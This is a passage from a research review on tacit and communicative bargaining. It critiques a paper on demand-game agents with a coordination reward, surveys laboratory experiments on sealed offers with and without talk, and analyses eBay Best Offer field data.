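which is its share of the last two demands, scaled up or down to fit the 10 crowns. After demands of 3 and 3, it aims at 5. The one exception is that if the demands overshot and its own was 5 or less, it aims at the same amount again, since the other player must have asked for too much. Its actual demand varies at random around the aim. When the aim is 5, it demands exactly 5 about 40 percent of the time.

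Suppose this opponent is about to demand 6 and there is no random variation. A player that cares only about the current round demands 4. The opponent then keeps demanding 6, and the player earns 40 crowns over ten rounds. If the player instead deliberately makes the first round fail by demanding 9, both get nothing in that round, but this lowers the opponent's next demand to 10 × 6/15 = 4 without any communication. The player can then take 6 crowns in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 54.

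### A reward for using the whole sum

A player that cared only about money would have good reason to demand 9 in that example. The reward that Guy and colleagues define makes such a move less attractive. For a player who demands *a* while its opponent demands *b*, it is

*a*(1 − *w*) · [demands fit] − *w*|10 − (*a* + *b*)|.

The bracket equals 1 if the demands add up to 10 or less, and 0 otherwise. Each player has its own weight *w*, between 0 and 1. A player with a weight of 0 cares only about its own money, while one with a weight of 1 cares only about how far the demands are from adding up to 10.

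If the weight is 0.5 and the opponent demands 3, a demand of 4 earns a reward of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A demand of 7 would earn 3.5, and a demand of 8 would earn −0.5. In the unequal contest above, demanding 9 against 6 misses the total by 5, so a player with a weight of 1 would demand 4 and leave the opponent 6.

Guy and colleagues expect this term to lead players to negotiate through their demands. If the players leave money unclaimed, each sees it and may ask for more next time. If they ask for too much, one or both may ask for less. But two players who adjust at the same time can easily overcorrect. Suppose both demand 3, see that 4 crowns were left, and each add 4. They then demand 7 each and get nothing. If each responds by subtracting the 4 crowns of excess, both are back at 3. A player can avoid this only by predicting how much the other will adjust, so the reward needs to be paired with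 an opponent model.

The term rewards using the whole sum, whether or not the split is fair, so demands of 9 and 1 satisfy it as well as demands of 5 and 5. A player who knew the opponent would demand 3, and who considered only the current round, would demand 7 even with a weight of 0. The second term changes that choice only when the player is uncertain about what the opponent will do.

Its effect under uncertainty is easiest to calculate at a weight of 1. The reward is then −|10 − *a* − *b*|, so a player looking one round ahead wants its demand to be as close as possible to 10 − *b*, the amount its opponent leaves. Raising the demand by one crown brings it closer if the opponent leaves more than the current demand, and moves it further away otherwise. The player gains by raising its demand until these two outcomes are equally likely, which happens at the median of the amounts the opponent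 might leave. It therefore demands 10 minus the median of the demands it expects from its opponent.

This is not always a good way to avoid waste. Suppose a player expects its opponent to demand 4 with probability 40 percent, 6 with probability 30 percent and 7 with probability 30 percent. The median is 6, so a player with a weight of 1 demands 4. A player with a weight of 0 demands 3, because that demand always fits and earns 3 crowns, while a demand of 4 earns 2.80 on average.

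| Player's demand | Chance that the demands fit | Player's expected profit | Both players' expected profit | Average distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3.00 | 8.50 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.80 | 6.20 | 1.1 |

The player that cares only about using the sum therefore wastes more of it than the player that cares only about money. At any weight above one third, a player looking one round ahead would choose 4. This happens because the formula counts an overshoot of one crown as a loss of 1, the same as leaving one crown unclaimed. But as Guy and colleagues themselves explain, a failed round loses the entire 10, whatever the size of the overshoot. If the formula counted a failure as a loss of 10, even a player with a weight of 1 would demand 3.

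### Two formulas that disagree

Guy and colleagues also present a simplified version of the reward. If the demands fit, both the definition and the simplified version give *a* − *w*(10 − *b*). If the demands overshoot, the definition gives −*w*(*a* + *b* − 10), but the simplified version gives −*w*(10 − *b*). With *a* = 8, *b* = 3 and *w* = 0.5, the reward is −0.5 by the definition and −3.5 by the simplified version.

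The difference affects what a player should do. In the simplified version, the penalty is *w*(10 − *b*) whether or not the demands fit, so it doesn't depend on the player's own demand. A player looking one round ahead would then make the same demand at every weight (3 in the example above). The weight could matter only through later rounds, by making the player prefer situations where its opponent asks for more, which is an odd goal for a self-interested bargainer.

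Guy and colleagues refer to the original definition when they describe the tests, so the error may be confined to the simplified formula. However, some of the reported results follow from neither version.

### The five tests

Guy and colleagues used 11 weights between 0 and 1. In the first two tests, only player A had a weight, because player B followed the rule described above. In the other three, both players planned with the new reward, and the researchers tried all 121 combinations of their weights. The table gives averages over these settings. The success rate is the share of rounds in which the demands were compatible. Total profit can be at most 600 crowns, and the last column divides it by the number of successful rounds.

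| Test | Player A | Player B | Success rate | Total profit | Per successful round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans with a fixed, rough model of B's rule | Follows the rule | 51.5% | 272 | 8.8 |
| 2 | Plans and learns from a uniform prior | Follows the rule | 66.4% | 365 | 9.2 |
| 3 | Plans with a fixed uniform model | Same as A | 76.6% | 438 | 9.5 |
| 4 | Plans and learns from a uniform prior | Same as A | 92.2% | 535 | 9.7 |
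| 5 | Plans and learns, starting from 30 practice rounds | Same as A | 97.5% | 565 | 9.7 |

Efficiency rises from 45 percent in Test 1 to 94 percent in Test 5, mostly because the players agree more often. Even in Test 1, they claimed 8.8 of the 10 crowns when their demands were compatible.

In Test 1, player A knew the form of B's rule but thought B's demands were much more scattered than they were. When B aimed at 5, A put the chance of B demanding exactly 5 at 15 percent, but the true chance was 40 percent. The success rate ranged from 28 to 95 percent depending on A's weight. Guy and colleagues write that profits rose with the weight, but the rise was not steady, since they also report that A's profit and the success rate were lowest at a weight of 0.5 and highest at 1.

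With learning, the average rose in Test 2 and the range of success rates narrowed to between 62 and 75 percent, but the highest total profit fell from 487 crowns to 406. A's weight now made little difference. The two tests don't isolate the effect of learning, because A began Test 1 with a rough version of the correct rule and Test 2 with no information about B.

Randomness in B's demands also limits how well any player can do against B. If B aims at 5 and A demands 5, their demands are compatible only about 70 percent of the time, even if A knows B's rule exactly. A could reduce failures by demanding less, but B would respond by demanding more.

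Each weight in the first two tests seems to have been used in only one 60-round game. The average success rate in Test 1, for instance, is exactly what 340 successes in 660 rounds would give. Guy and colleagues don't report how much the results would vary if they repeated the games. They also give the minimum total profit in Test 3 as 504 crowns, which must be wrong because the mean is 438. No player earned less than 179 crowns in that test, so the true minimum total must lie between 358 and 438.

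### The weight should have made no difference in Test 3

Test 3 is the main evidence that the special reward helps players coordinate. Neither player learned, and each assumed that its opponent was equally likely to demand any amount from 1 to 9. Guy and colleagues report that the players succeeded in every round when both weights were at least 0.5, and did less well otherwise. They conclude that bargaining is more profitable when players care about using the whole sum.

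This result does not follow from their definitions. Against an opponent whose demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9, a demand of *a* fits with probability (10 − *a*)/9. Its expected profit is *a*(10 − *a*)/9, which is 2.78 crowns for a demand of 5 and 2.67 for a demand of 4 or 6. The average distance between the sum of the two demands and 10 is also smallest at 5, where it is 2.22 crowns, compared with 2.33 at 4 or 6. Because 5 is best for both parts of the reward, it is best at every weight.

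Planning ahead makes no difference, because a player with this model believes that its demands do not influence what its opponent does next. In the simplified version of the formula, the penalty does not depend on the player's own demand, and 5 still gives the highest expected profit. Both players in every pair in Test 3 should therefore have demanded 5 in every round, whatever their weights.

Only the best reported results match this prediction. The game starts from preset demands of 3 and 3, and if these count as the first round, 59 further rounds at 5 crowns give each player 298 crowns, the highest individual profit in Test 3. The average success rate of 76.58 percent is what one would get if the 36 combinations with both weights at 0.5 or more succeeded in all 60 rounds and the other 85 succeeded in exactly 40. The reported effect of the weight would then be a single jump at 0.5, where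 the formulas imply no change.

The same problem arises in Test 4. Each player begins with a uniform prior and so demands 5. It then sees the other demand 5 and raises its estimate of the probability that the other will do so again, which makes 5 an even better choice. The players should have agreed every time in this test too, yet the average success rate was 92.2 percent and the lowest was 52 percent.

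The simulation program must have differed from the printed description, perhaps in how it represented the uniform model or calculated the reward. Until someone identifies the difference, the jump at 0.5 is not good evidence that the second term encourages cooperation.

### What learning adds and what the reward adds

Judging by the averages alone, learning seems to have helped more than the reward did once both players planned ahead. Tests 3 and 4 used the same rewards and the same 121 combinations of weights, and differed only in whether the players updated their models. Learning raised the average success rate by 15.6 percentage points and total profit by 97 crowns. In Test 5, starting with a trained model added another 5.3 points and 30 crowns. But those players had 90 rounds of experience by the end, and the first 30 did not count towards their scores, so part of this gain comes from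 leaving out the rounds in which they knew least.

The gain from learning was largest where both weights were 0.5 or less. Guy and colleagues report that players with low weights in Test 5 made compatible demands nearly all the time and earned much higher profits than before. A player with a weight of 0 gets no reward for using the whole sum, so if such players coordinate well after learning about each other, the second term isn't necessary for coordination. The term may help players that can't learn, but the evidence comes mainly from Test 1, where its effect was uneven, and from the unexplained results of Test 3.

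Other models also reach equal division without a bonus for using the whole sum. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) describes a population in which pairs play a demand game over 10 units, and each player can demand 3, 5 or 7. The game has three equilibria: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. Strategies that earn more become more common, and populations are more likely to settle on demanding 5 than on unequal demands.

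Players earn more on average when everyone demands 5 than when some demand 3 and the rest demand 7. If everyone demands 5, everyone earns 5. In the mixed population, players who demand 3 always get it, while those who demand 7 get it only when they meet someone who demands 3. The two demands yield the same average payoff, 3, when three sevenths of the players demand 3.

Individual learners can reach a similar result in the ultimatum game. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes players that use Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action and updates it after every round. These players arrived at fair divisions even though their only reward was their own payoff. Because responders learned from past rounds and valued future rewards, they stopped accepting low offers and held out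 for higher ones.

Comparing learning and non-learning players, each with and without the extra reward, would separate the two influences. Recording the two parts of the reward separately would also help. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) uses a design of this kind for the ultimatum game. Its learners keep separate tables for expected payoffs and fairness, and combine the two into a single score when they choose an action. The model of Guy and colleagues combines the two parts before the player starts planning.

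### A weak comparison player

Guy and colleagues conclude that their method brings each player more profit than the rule-based one. When the two kinds of player met, however, the rule-based player earned slightly more, averaging 142 crowns against 131 in Test 1 and 185 against 181 in Test 2. Guy and colleagues suggest that the planning player in Test 1 cooperated while using the wrong model and had to adapt to an opponent that never adapted in return.

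The claim of higher profits depends on comparing players from different games. Guy and colleagues report that a player's average profit rose by more than 50 percent with an uninformative prior and by about 65 percent with an informative one. The planning players in Tests 4 and 5 earned 45 and 53 percent more, respectively, than the rule-based player in Test 2, and 89 and almost 100 percent more than the one in Test 1. But the planning players also faced better opponents, so their own method can't account for the whole difference. A test of two rule-based players against each other would have shown how much of the gain came from replacing both, but Guy and colleagues did not run one.

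A player that always demanded 5, with no model and no planning, would be an even simpler baseline and a harder one to beat. Against the rule-based opponent, as the paper describes it, this player would succeed in about 70 percent of rounds and earn about 210 crowns over a game. The learning player in Test 2 earned 181 on average and never more than 190 at any weight. Two players who always demanded 5 would share all 600 crowns, more than the average in any of the five tests.

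Always demanding 5 works because the sum is known and the players are in identical positions, so an equal split is an obvious choice. A learning method would be more useful if there were no obvious solution, or if the opponent insisted on something else. Even then, it might learn to give in. If an opponent has demanded 8 in every round, the learner expects another 8 and does best in the short run by demanding 2. It may never find out whether the opponent would have backed down after a few failures. Some players in Test 5 earned as much as 328 crowns. Since no pair earned more than 596, their opponents got at most 268, so learning did not always lead to an equal split.

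In Tests 3 to 5, each player also faced another player of the same design. There is some evidence that similarity makes coordination easier. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 276 pairs of language models play eight games, including a five-round demand game over one dollar. In the games that called for cooperation, pairs did better when their internal representations of the same texts were more similar. Each model saw the other's reasoning as well as its demand after every round, so the negotiation was not purely indirect. Still, the finding suggests that pairing two players of the same design is a favourable test.

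### Why the result does not carry over to private limits

The players are uncertain about each other's weights and habits, but unlike a buyer and seller with private limits, they know how much there is to divide. Any two demands that add up to 10 or less benefit both players, so neither has to decide whether to walk away.

Private limits would also make the second term of the reward impossible to calculate. After each round of the demand game, a player can add up the two demands and see how far the total is from 10. If the seller asks 60 dollars for the bicycle and the buyer offers 50, both can see the 10-dollar gap between the offers, but neither can see how much surplus they would lose without a deal, which could be 30 dollars or nothing. The seller would first have to estimate the buyer's limit, which players of the demand game don't have to do.

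Failure also costs less in this game than in most negotiations. A failed round costs each player only its share of 10 crowns, and the next round brings another 10, so the players can afford to learn from failures. The buyer and seller of a bicycle may lose their only chance at a deal, and they have a few offers to learn from instead of 60 completed games. The model is therefore closer to two firms dividing a recurring order than to a one-time sale.

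Finally, Guy and colleagues never let their players send messages. Their tests can show that two programs coordinate through their demands, but not whether they do so as well as programs that can also send messages. Two players able to talk could agree on 5 and 5 before the first round. People sometimes find such a solution without talking, so a fair comparison would measure how much messages add by giving the same players the same sum and letting only some pairs exchange messages before each demand.

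*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) includes two games that come closer to this comparison. In Split No-Comm, two agents simultaneously propose how many of 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls to keep, and both can see what each item is worth to each of them. In Trust-and-Split, the agents tell each other about their hands and negotiate before making proposals, so the games differ both in what the agents know at the start and in whether they talk. Split No-Comm also penalizes excessive demands less than the Nash demand game does, because agents who together ask for more of an item than there is still receive shares in proportion to their demands.

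## Laboratory experiments: people bargaining with and without talk

In theory, players of the sealed-offer game whose limits are spread evenly over the same range can realise at most 84 percent of the surplus, whether or not they talk first. Experimenters can test this because they assign the limits. For example, they tell one participant that an imaginary object is worth 70 dollars and another that supplying it would cost 40, then pay each the difference between the price and their limit. The sums are usually in a laboratory currency worth much less than dollars.

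### Sealed offers in silence

Radner and Schotter ran eight experiments of this kind for *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989). Their participants captured a large part of the gains from trade without talking. The game has many equilibria, but the participants' offers broadly resembled those in the linear equilibrium, where both sides shade their offers by a straight-line rule.

The resemblance is weak evidence that people work out an equilibrium. In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, an earlier version of their paper on honest traders, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out that much simpler reasoning leads to the same average offers. A buyer who thinks every ask from 0 to 100 is equally likely does best to bid two thirds of their limit, which is 46.67 for a limit of 70. A buyer who expects sellers to reason this way concludes that they will never ask less than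 33, and bids 57.78. If a quarter of the buyers are the first kind and the rest are the second, the average bid is 55, as in the linear equilibrium. The same mixture of sellers produces the equilibrium ask.

People also shade their offers when they have no reason to. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012), a buyer who made a deal earned their own limit minus the seller's ask, and the seller earned the buyer's bid minus their own limit. A buyer with a limit of 70 facing an ask of 50 earned 20 whether they bid 50, 60 or 70, so bidding below 70 could only lose them deals. If both sides bid honestly, each earns the whole gain from the trade, as in the subsidised scheme used to prove the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The instructions stated plainly that a student's own offers affected only whether they made a deal, yet the 40 students still shaded their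 offers over 50 rounds. Habit may therefore explain some of the shading in the ordinary game.

Silent players sometimes fall well short of 84 percent of the surplus. In *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*, Sopher and Sopher (2012) had 18 people play 49 rounds with limits spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the players captured 73 percent. On average, a buyer with a limit of 70 bid about 60 and a seller with a limit of 40 asked about 47, so both shaded less than in the linear equilibrium. If everyone had followed these average patterns, the group would have captured about 93 percent. The reported variation around the averages looks too small to explain a shortfall of 20 points, so one of the figures in this preliminary paper may be wrong.

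### One price that both sides write down

Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, let some pairs communicate before making sealed offers. These pairs realised more of the surplus than any equilibrium allows, especially if they met face to face. Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023) note in *Behind the Screens* that face-to-face pairs in that experiment also traded more often than pairs who wrote to each other or had no contact.

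Valley and colleagues' main contribution was to explain how the pairs did it. Many pairs agreed on a single price while talking, and both then wrote it down. The bicycle's buyer and seller, with limits of 70 and 40, might agree on 55. The agreement isn't binding, but neither can gain by breaking it. Players who can't talk have no agreed price, and the margins they leave for safety and profit sometimes prevent a deal.

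The pairs did better than they would have with a fixed price of 50, because their prices reflected both limits. But to find such a price, the two sides have to reveal something about their limits, which gives them a reason to lie. Since the pairs exceeded the Myerson–Satterthwaite bound, some participants must have passed up money they could have earned by lying, or failed to see how to earn it.

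McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication*, compared the same three conditions: no communication, written messages and face-to-face talk. Pairs who could communicate realised 98 percent of the surplus. McGinn and colleagues attribute this to disclosure and reciprocity. A buyer who reveals a limit of 70 takes a risk, because the seller could then demand 69. If the seller also reveals a limit of 40, both know how much there is to divide, and the midpoint is an obvious choice.

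With limits spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, a group could capture 98 percent of the available surplus and still miss 16 percent of its worthwhile deals, if the missed deals were those with a surplus below about 8 dollars.

Whether people disclose their limits depends on how they regard the other side. In *Trust and Truth*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2009) first had anonymous pairs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The same pairs then bargained with private limits. Communication greatly increased efficiency if both had cooperated, but had no significant effect on the outcome if one had defected. Pairs in which both cooperated may just have contained more honest people. But the partner's conduct mattered too, since cooperators bid more aggressively and lied more about their limits if their partner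 had defected.

A reluctance to lie can also help when only one side has private information. In *The Aversion to Lying*, Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009) studied sellers of labour who knew their own skill and could describe it in a message before the buyer decided whether to hire. Communication raised efficiency because many sellers told the truth.

### A smaller gain in Nottingham

In the Nottingham experiment by Possajennikov and Saran, the seller's limit was 10 or 70 points and the buyer's was 30 or 90, all equally likely. Even without talk, every worthwhile deal goes through in the equilibrium where sellers at 10 and buyers at 30 name 30, and sellers at 70 and buyers at 90 name 70.

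Participants did not find this solution without talking. In two further sessions of 16 people each, every pair talked face to face for three minutes before making their offers. The table shows how often each combination of limits led to a trade.

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Surplus | Trades without talk | Trades after talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 85% | 94% |
| 70 | 90 | 20 | 55% | 79% |
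| 10 | 30 | 20 | 44% | 62% |
| 70 | 30 | None | 2% | 0% |

Talk helped most where the surplus was small. Possajennikov and Saran report an efficiency of 88 percent with talk, but the random draws in those sessions favoured low costs and high values. If the three worthwhile combinations had been equally common, efficiency at these trade rates would have been 86 percent with talk and 73 percent without.

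Talk may not account for the whole difference. The participants who talked earned £1 for every 10 points, five times the rate for those who played the same game in silence. They also played eight rounds instead of 40 and never met the same partner twice.

As in the earlier experiments, successful pairs either told each other their limits or agreed on one price. Others failed because someone lied about their limit and the conversation ended in deadlock. Lies may have done more damage here because they had to be large. Buyers had a limit of either 90 or 30, so a buyer at 90 who lied had to claim 30, which ruled out any deal with a seller at 70. Where limits can take any value, a buyer can understate theirs by five dollars and usually still leave room for a deal.

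In some of the silent sessions, the honest traders were computers that always offered their true limits, and participants knew they had a 25 percent chance of facing one. Participants did not shade their offers more to exploit this. More trades went through, mainly because the computers were easy to trade with.

### One message from the seller

Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra (2023), in *Competition modulates buyers' reaction to sellers' cheap talk*, allowed much less communication. The buyer made one bid, which the seller accepted or refused. In some sessions, the seller could first send a non-binding price request, which in theory should be useless.

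However, sellers with higher costs asked for more, and buyers took this into account. Costs ran from 0 to 100,000 units and buyers' limits from 50,000 to 150,000, with 10,000 units worth one euro. When sellers could send requests, a buyer with a limit of 100,000 bid about 120 units more if the seller's cost was 1,000 units higher. Without requests, the bid hardly depended on the cost.

The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose only from 68.0 to 69.5 percent. The clearest change was among pairs with a surplus below 20,000 units, where the share rose from about 19 to 36 percent. Onderstal and colleagues conclude that requests improve efficiency because they help close marginal deals. But these deals are worth so little that the additional ones would raise efficiency by only about 0.4 percentage points of the available surplus.

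A request can also make agreement less likely. Onderstal and colleagues cite an experiment by Rankin (2003) with the ultimatum game, which has no private limits. When responders could tell proposers the least they would accept, proposers offered less and responders refused more often. A single demand gives the other side nothing to reciprocate, whereas the pairs who reached 98 percent could exchange information.

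### Face to face, in writing and on a screen

Onderstal and colleagues report that Valley, Moag and Bazerman (1998) compared negotiation face to face, by telephone and in writing. People who met face to face told the truth more often, reached more deals that benefited both sides and ended in deadlock less often.

Anonymous typed chat may not help bargainers. In Sopher and Sopher's experiment, participants who could chat by computer after learning their limits captured 70 percent of the surplus, compared with 73 percent for those who could not chat. Still, the chat conveyed some information. Sellers asked about 14 cents more for every extra dollar in the buyer's limit, so some evidently used what they learned to charge more. Buyers also bid about 9 cents more for every extra dollar in the seller's limit.

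A third group chatted before learning their limits and captured 81 percent. Nobody had a limit to hide yet, and a pair could agree on a general policy, such as bidding a fixed amount below whatever limit the buyer received. Sopher and Sopher ran only one session of each kind, with 18 to 20 people, so differences between the groups could account for some of these gaps.

A formal agreement produced better results. Each side could opt to report its limit and share the surplus equally, and both learned the true limits after the trade. Efficiency rose to 87 percent when players could opt in before learning their own limits and to 82 percent when they could opt in afterwards, even though only about 60 percent did so. When players could also chat, efficiency rose to 90 and 84 percent, respectively.

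Backstrom and colleagues compared face-to-face bargaining with digital chat in a game where both sides knew all the payoffs. One player, the Controller, could choose an outcome alone or negotiate for a better one. In an example from the earlier experiments they based the game on, the Controller can take 11 dollars and leave the other player with nothing. Another outcome gives the Controller 4 dollars and the other player 10, for a total of 14, the highest available. Both gain if the other player pays the Controller between 7 and 10 dollars to accept that outcome.

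Moving from face-to-face talk to chat reduced the share of efficient decisions by 22.5 percentage points. In the later rounds, nearly all face-to-face pairs chose an efficient outcome, compared with at most about 80 percent of pairs who chatted. Controllers in the chat sessions often rejected proposals and took the outcome that was best for them. They were more than four times as likely as face-to-face controllers to put their own earnings first.

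The face-to-face Controllers, by contrast, consistently gave up money. A Controller who agreed to split the 14 dollars equally would earn 7, but could have taken 11 without anyone's consent. Such a deal is efficient but violates individual rationality, because the Controller earns less than they would without a deal. Part of the advantage of meeting in person may therefore be that people accept deals they would refuse on a screen. Backstrom and colleagues suggest that Controllers wanted to avoid an awkward confrontation, since a real preference for fairness would also have appeared in chat.

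The wider research on communication media is inconsistent. In *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other*, Nadler and Shestowsky report that negotiators who used computers reached worse joint outcomes than those who met in person in some studies, while other studies found no difference. Faster conversation is also not always fairer. In an experiment on car sales that they describe, sellers who knew more about the car than the buyers did negotiated better deals for themselves by instant messaging, but not by e-mail, where buyers had time to think.

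### Learning from offers alone

Experience in the sealed-offer game does little to make up for the lack of talk. In Nottingham, silent participants learned the result of each round, but their efficiency hardly changed over 40 rounds. Players can learn something from the results about how people bid in general, but not about the next partner's limit. They need several offers from the same person to learn that.

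Comola and Fafchamps (2021) found in *Experimental Evidence on Semi-structured Bargaining with Private Information* that looser bargaining protocols were far more efficient than a sealed-bid auction. But their participants traded in a market with a variety of goods, so some of the gain may have come from finding better partners rather than learning more about one partner.

Research on negotiation styles uses "indirect" in a broader sense. Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation Behavior When Cultures Collide*, compared American and Japanese negotiators. The Americans tended to exchange information directly, by asking and answering questions about what each side wanted. Japanese negotiators dealing with each other relied more on offers, from which each side could infer the other's priorities. They became more direct when they negotiated with Americans. However, the Japanese negotiators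 could talk the whole time, so their success doesn't show that silent bargainers would do as well.

The medium can also shift the balance between questions and offers. Morris, Nadler and colleagues (2000) found in *Schmooze or Lose* that people negotiating by e-mail exchanged more offers covering several issues than people negotiating face to face, and asked fewer of the clarifying questions that prevent misunderstandings.

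Silent players can sometimes coordinate without learning anything about each other, because one solution stands out. Schelling called such a solution a focal point and tested the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When he asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from this group would match about 76 percent of the time.

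He then introduced a conflict of interest. If both players chose heads, the first got 3 dollars and the second got 2, and the amounts were reversed if both chose tails. Sixteen of 22 first players and 15 of 22 second players still chose heads. At these rates, random pairs would match 58 percent of the time, not much better than the 50 percent expected from tossing coins. The second players who chose heads accepted the smaller prize because they expected the first players to choose heads.

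In *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) studied a richer version in which pairs of players silently claimed discs on a screen. If their claims overlapped, neither earned anything. Players often used the position of the discs to decide who should take which, even when this gave one of them more than the other.

In these games, both players can see what there is to divide. But a buyer and seller with private limits don't know the midpoint between those limits, so they can't use it as a focal point until they have exchanged some information. *Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining* describes the benefit of talk in the experiment by Valley and colleagues as letting players exchange information and then coordinate on a focal point acceptable to both.

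Exchanging numbers may be a poor substitute for conversation even when the limits are not private. Backstrom and colleagues cite an experiment by Bochet and others (2006) in which people decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Cooperation was high when they talked face to face or in a chat room, but not when they could send only numerical signals. Unlike bargaining offers, however, those signals did not commit the people who sent them.

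### Assigned limits, small stakes and student participants

The experimenter tells participants in these experiments their exact limits. But someone selling a used bicycle may have only a rough idea of the least they would accept, and may change their mind during the conversation. Talking could help them work out what they want, or let a confident buyer talk them down. An experiment with assigned limits can't detect either effect.

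In most of these experiments, the researchers also tell each side how the other's limit was drawn. A buyer who knows that a seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 can judge whether the seller's claim is plausible. Without that knowledge, talk might be more useful because there is more to learn, or riskier because lies are harder to recognise.

The stakes were small. Participants in the Nottingham sessions without talk earned an average of £14.12 for up to two hours of play. At 20 pence for 10 points, a surplus of 20 points was worth 40 pence to the pair, so people gave up little money by being honest. Efficiency with talk should fall back towards the theoretical bound if people lie more when a lie is worth thousands of dollars, but it need not if they lie less because discovery would damage their reputation. The higher pay in the Nottingham talk sessions does not show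 how stakes affect lying, because Possajennikov and Saran did not test the same kind of talk at different stakes.

Many of the participants in these experiments were students. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) drew on a broader group of US adults, recruited online, who negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat with binding offers. The organisers told them that they were not competing with each other for the bonus, whereas most buyers and sellers think of themselves as competing. Every pair could chat, so the experiment does not compare bargaining with and without talk.

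## Field records from eBay and used-car sales

People who haggle on eBay or at a car auction have their own price limits and spend their own money. Records of their bargaining cover millions of negotiations, far more than any laboratory has run. But the records omit those limits, so when a negotiation fails, researchers cannot tell whether the two sides missed a worthwhile deal or were right to walk away.

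### Haggling on eBay

A seller who lists an item on eBay at a fixed price can also invite lower offers through a feature called Best Offer. The buyer and seller then take turns making offers, each of which expires after 48 hours. In 2012 and 2013, each side could make at most three offers. The buyer can pay the list price at any time, which caps the negotiated price. Sellers can also set two secret thresholds. eBay automatically accepts any offer above the higher one and declines any offer below the lower one.

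*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) describes bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings. One third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides know each other's limits. Most of the others ended in a delayed deal or no deal, which is easier to explain if the limits are private. Buyers and sellers in a stronger bargaining position usually got better results, as theory also predicts.

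Existing theories are worse at explaining how offers converged. Players conceded gradually and reciprocated each other's concessions. They also often split the difference between the two latest offers. If the bicycle's seller asks 90 dollars and the buyer offers 30, the midpoint is 60. An opening offer of 20 would lower it to 55, so a player who expects the other to split the difference has a reason to open with an extreme offer. In Rubinstein's model, patient players also make a nearly equal split, but of the surplus between their limits, and eBay users can't see each other's limits. Backus and colleagues interpret splitting the difference as a sign of fairness.

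*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) studies bargaining failure using part of the same data, a sample of 12,012 negotiations over 36 products, mostly used goods such as phones and game consoles. Only 30 percent ended in a sale, at an average of 84 percent of the list price. In the failed negotiations, the buyer's highest offer averaged 64 percent of the list price and the seller's lowest averaged 98 percent.

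### What a round asking price can signal

Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied eBay sellers who asked for round amounts, such as 200 dollars. These listings drew lower offers than listings at nearby, more precise prices, but they were more likely to sell. The researchers argued that sellers use round prices as cheap talk, signaling before anyone makes an offer that they are willing to take less in order to make a sale.

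Any seller can type a round number, so the signal is informative only if some sellers prefer not to send it. Suppose a round price leads to a sale at 80 dollars with probability 60 percent, and a precise price leads to a sale at 90 dollars with probability 40 percent. A seller with a limit of 40 dollars expects to gain 24 dollars from the round price and 20 from the precise one. A seller with a limit of 70 dollars expects to gain 6 dollars from the round price and 8 from the precise one. Because the two sellers prefer different kinds of price, a buyer can learn something about the seller's limit from the choice. Farrell and Gibbons described the same trade-off, between a better price and a better chance of a deal, for talk before sealed offers.

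### When eBay Germany allowed messages

American eBay buyers could attach a short message to an offer, but German buyers could send only a number. The German site apparently lacked the feature because it grew out of a copy of eBay that another company built in 1999 and soon sold to eBay. On 23 May 2016, the German website began to allow messages of up to 250 characters, but the mobile app did not change. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to estimate how messages affect the chance of a deal.

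Simply comparing negotiations with and without messages would have been misleading. Those with messages succeeded less often, but people wrote more often when the item was expensive, and expensive items are less likely to sell. People may also have used messages to justify unusually aggressive offers.

The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how success rates changed for desktop and mobile buyers in 3.3 million negotiations from the four weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. The average asking price was about 100 dollars, and 44 percent of the negotiations ended in a sale. After 23 May, the success rate rose by 0.46 percentage points among desktop buyers and by 0.06 points among mobile buyers. Without messages, the desktop rate would probably also have risen by 0.06 points, so the estimated effect of the new feature is the difference,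 0.40 points. Adjusting for price, product category, holidays, weather and other factors raised the estimate to 0.42 points, or roughly 3,700 additional deals in four weeks.

The method assumes that, without the change, desktop and mobile success rates would have moved in parallel. Backus and colleagues found no sign that the two rates had diverged in the six weeks before the change. The observable characteristics of the items people bargained over also stayed much the same.

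The average effect is small because few people used the feature. Backus and colleagues define compliers as negotiations that began after the change, had a desktop buyer, and included a message from at least one side. Compliers made up about 5.4 percent of the negotiations in which messages were possible. If the feature had no effect on the others, the whole gain of 0.42 points came from compliers, and their success rate must have risen by 0.42/0.054, or about 7.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is 3.3 to 12.2 points.

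The researchers report this as a 14 percent fall in bargaining breakdown, a relative figure obtained by dividing 7.7 by the overall failure rate of 56 percent. It corresponds to about 48 failures per hundred negotiations instead of 56.

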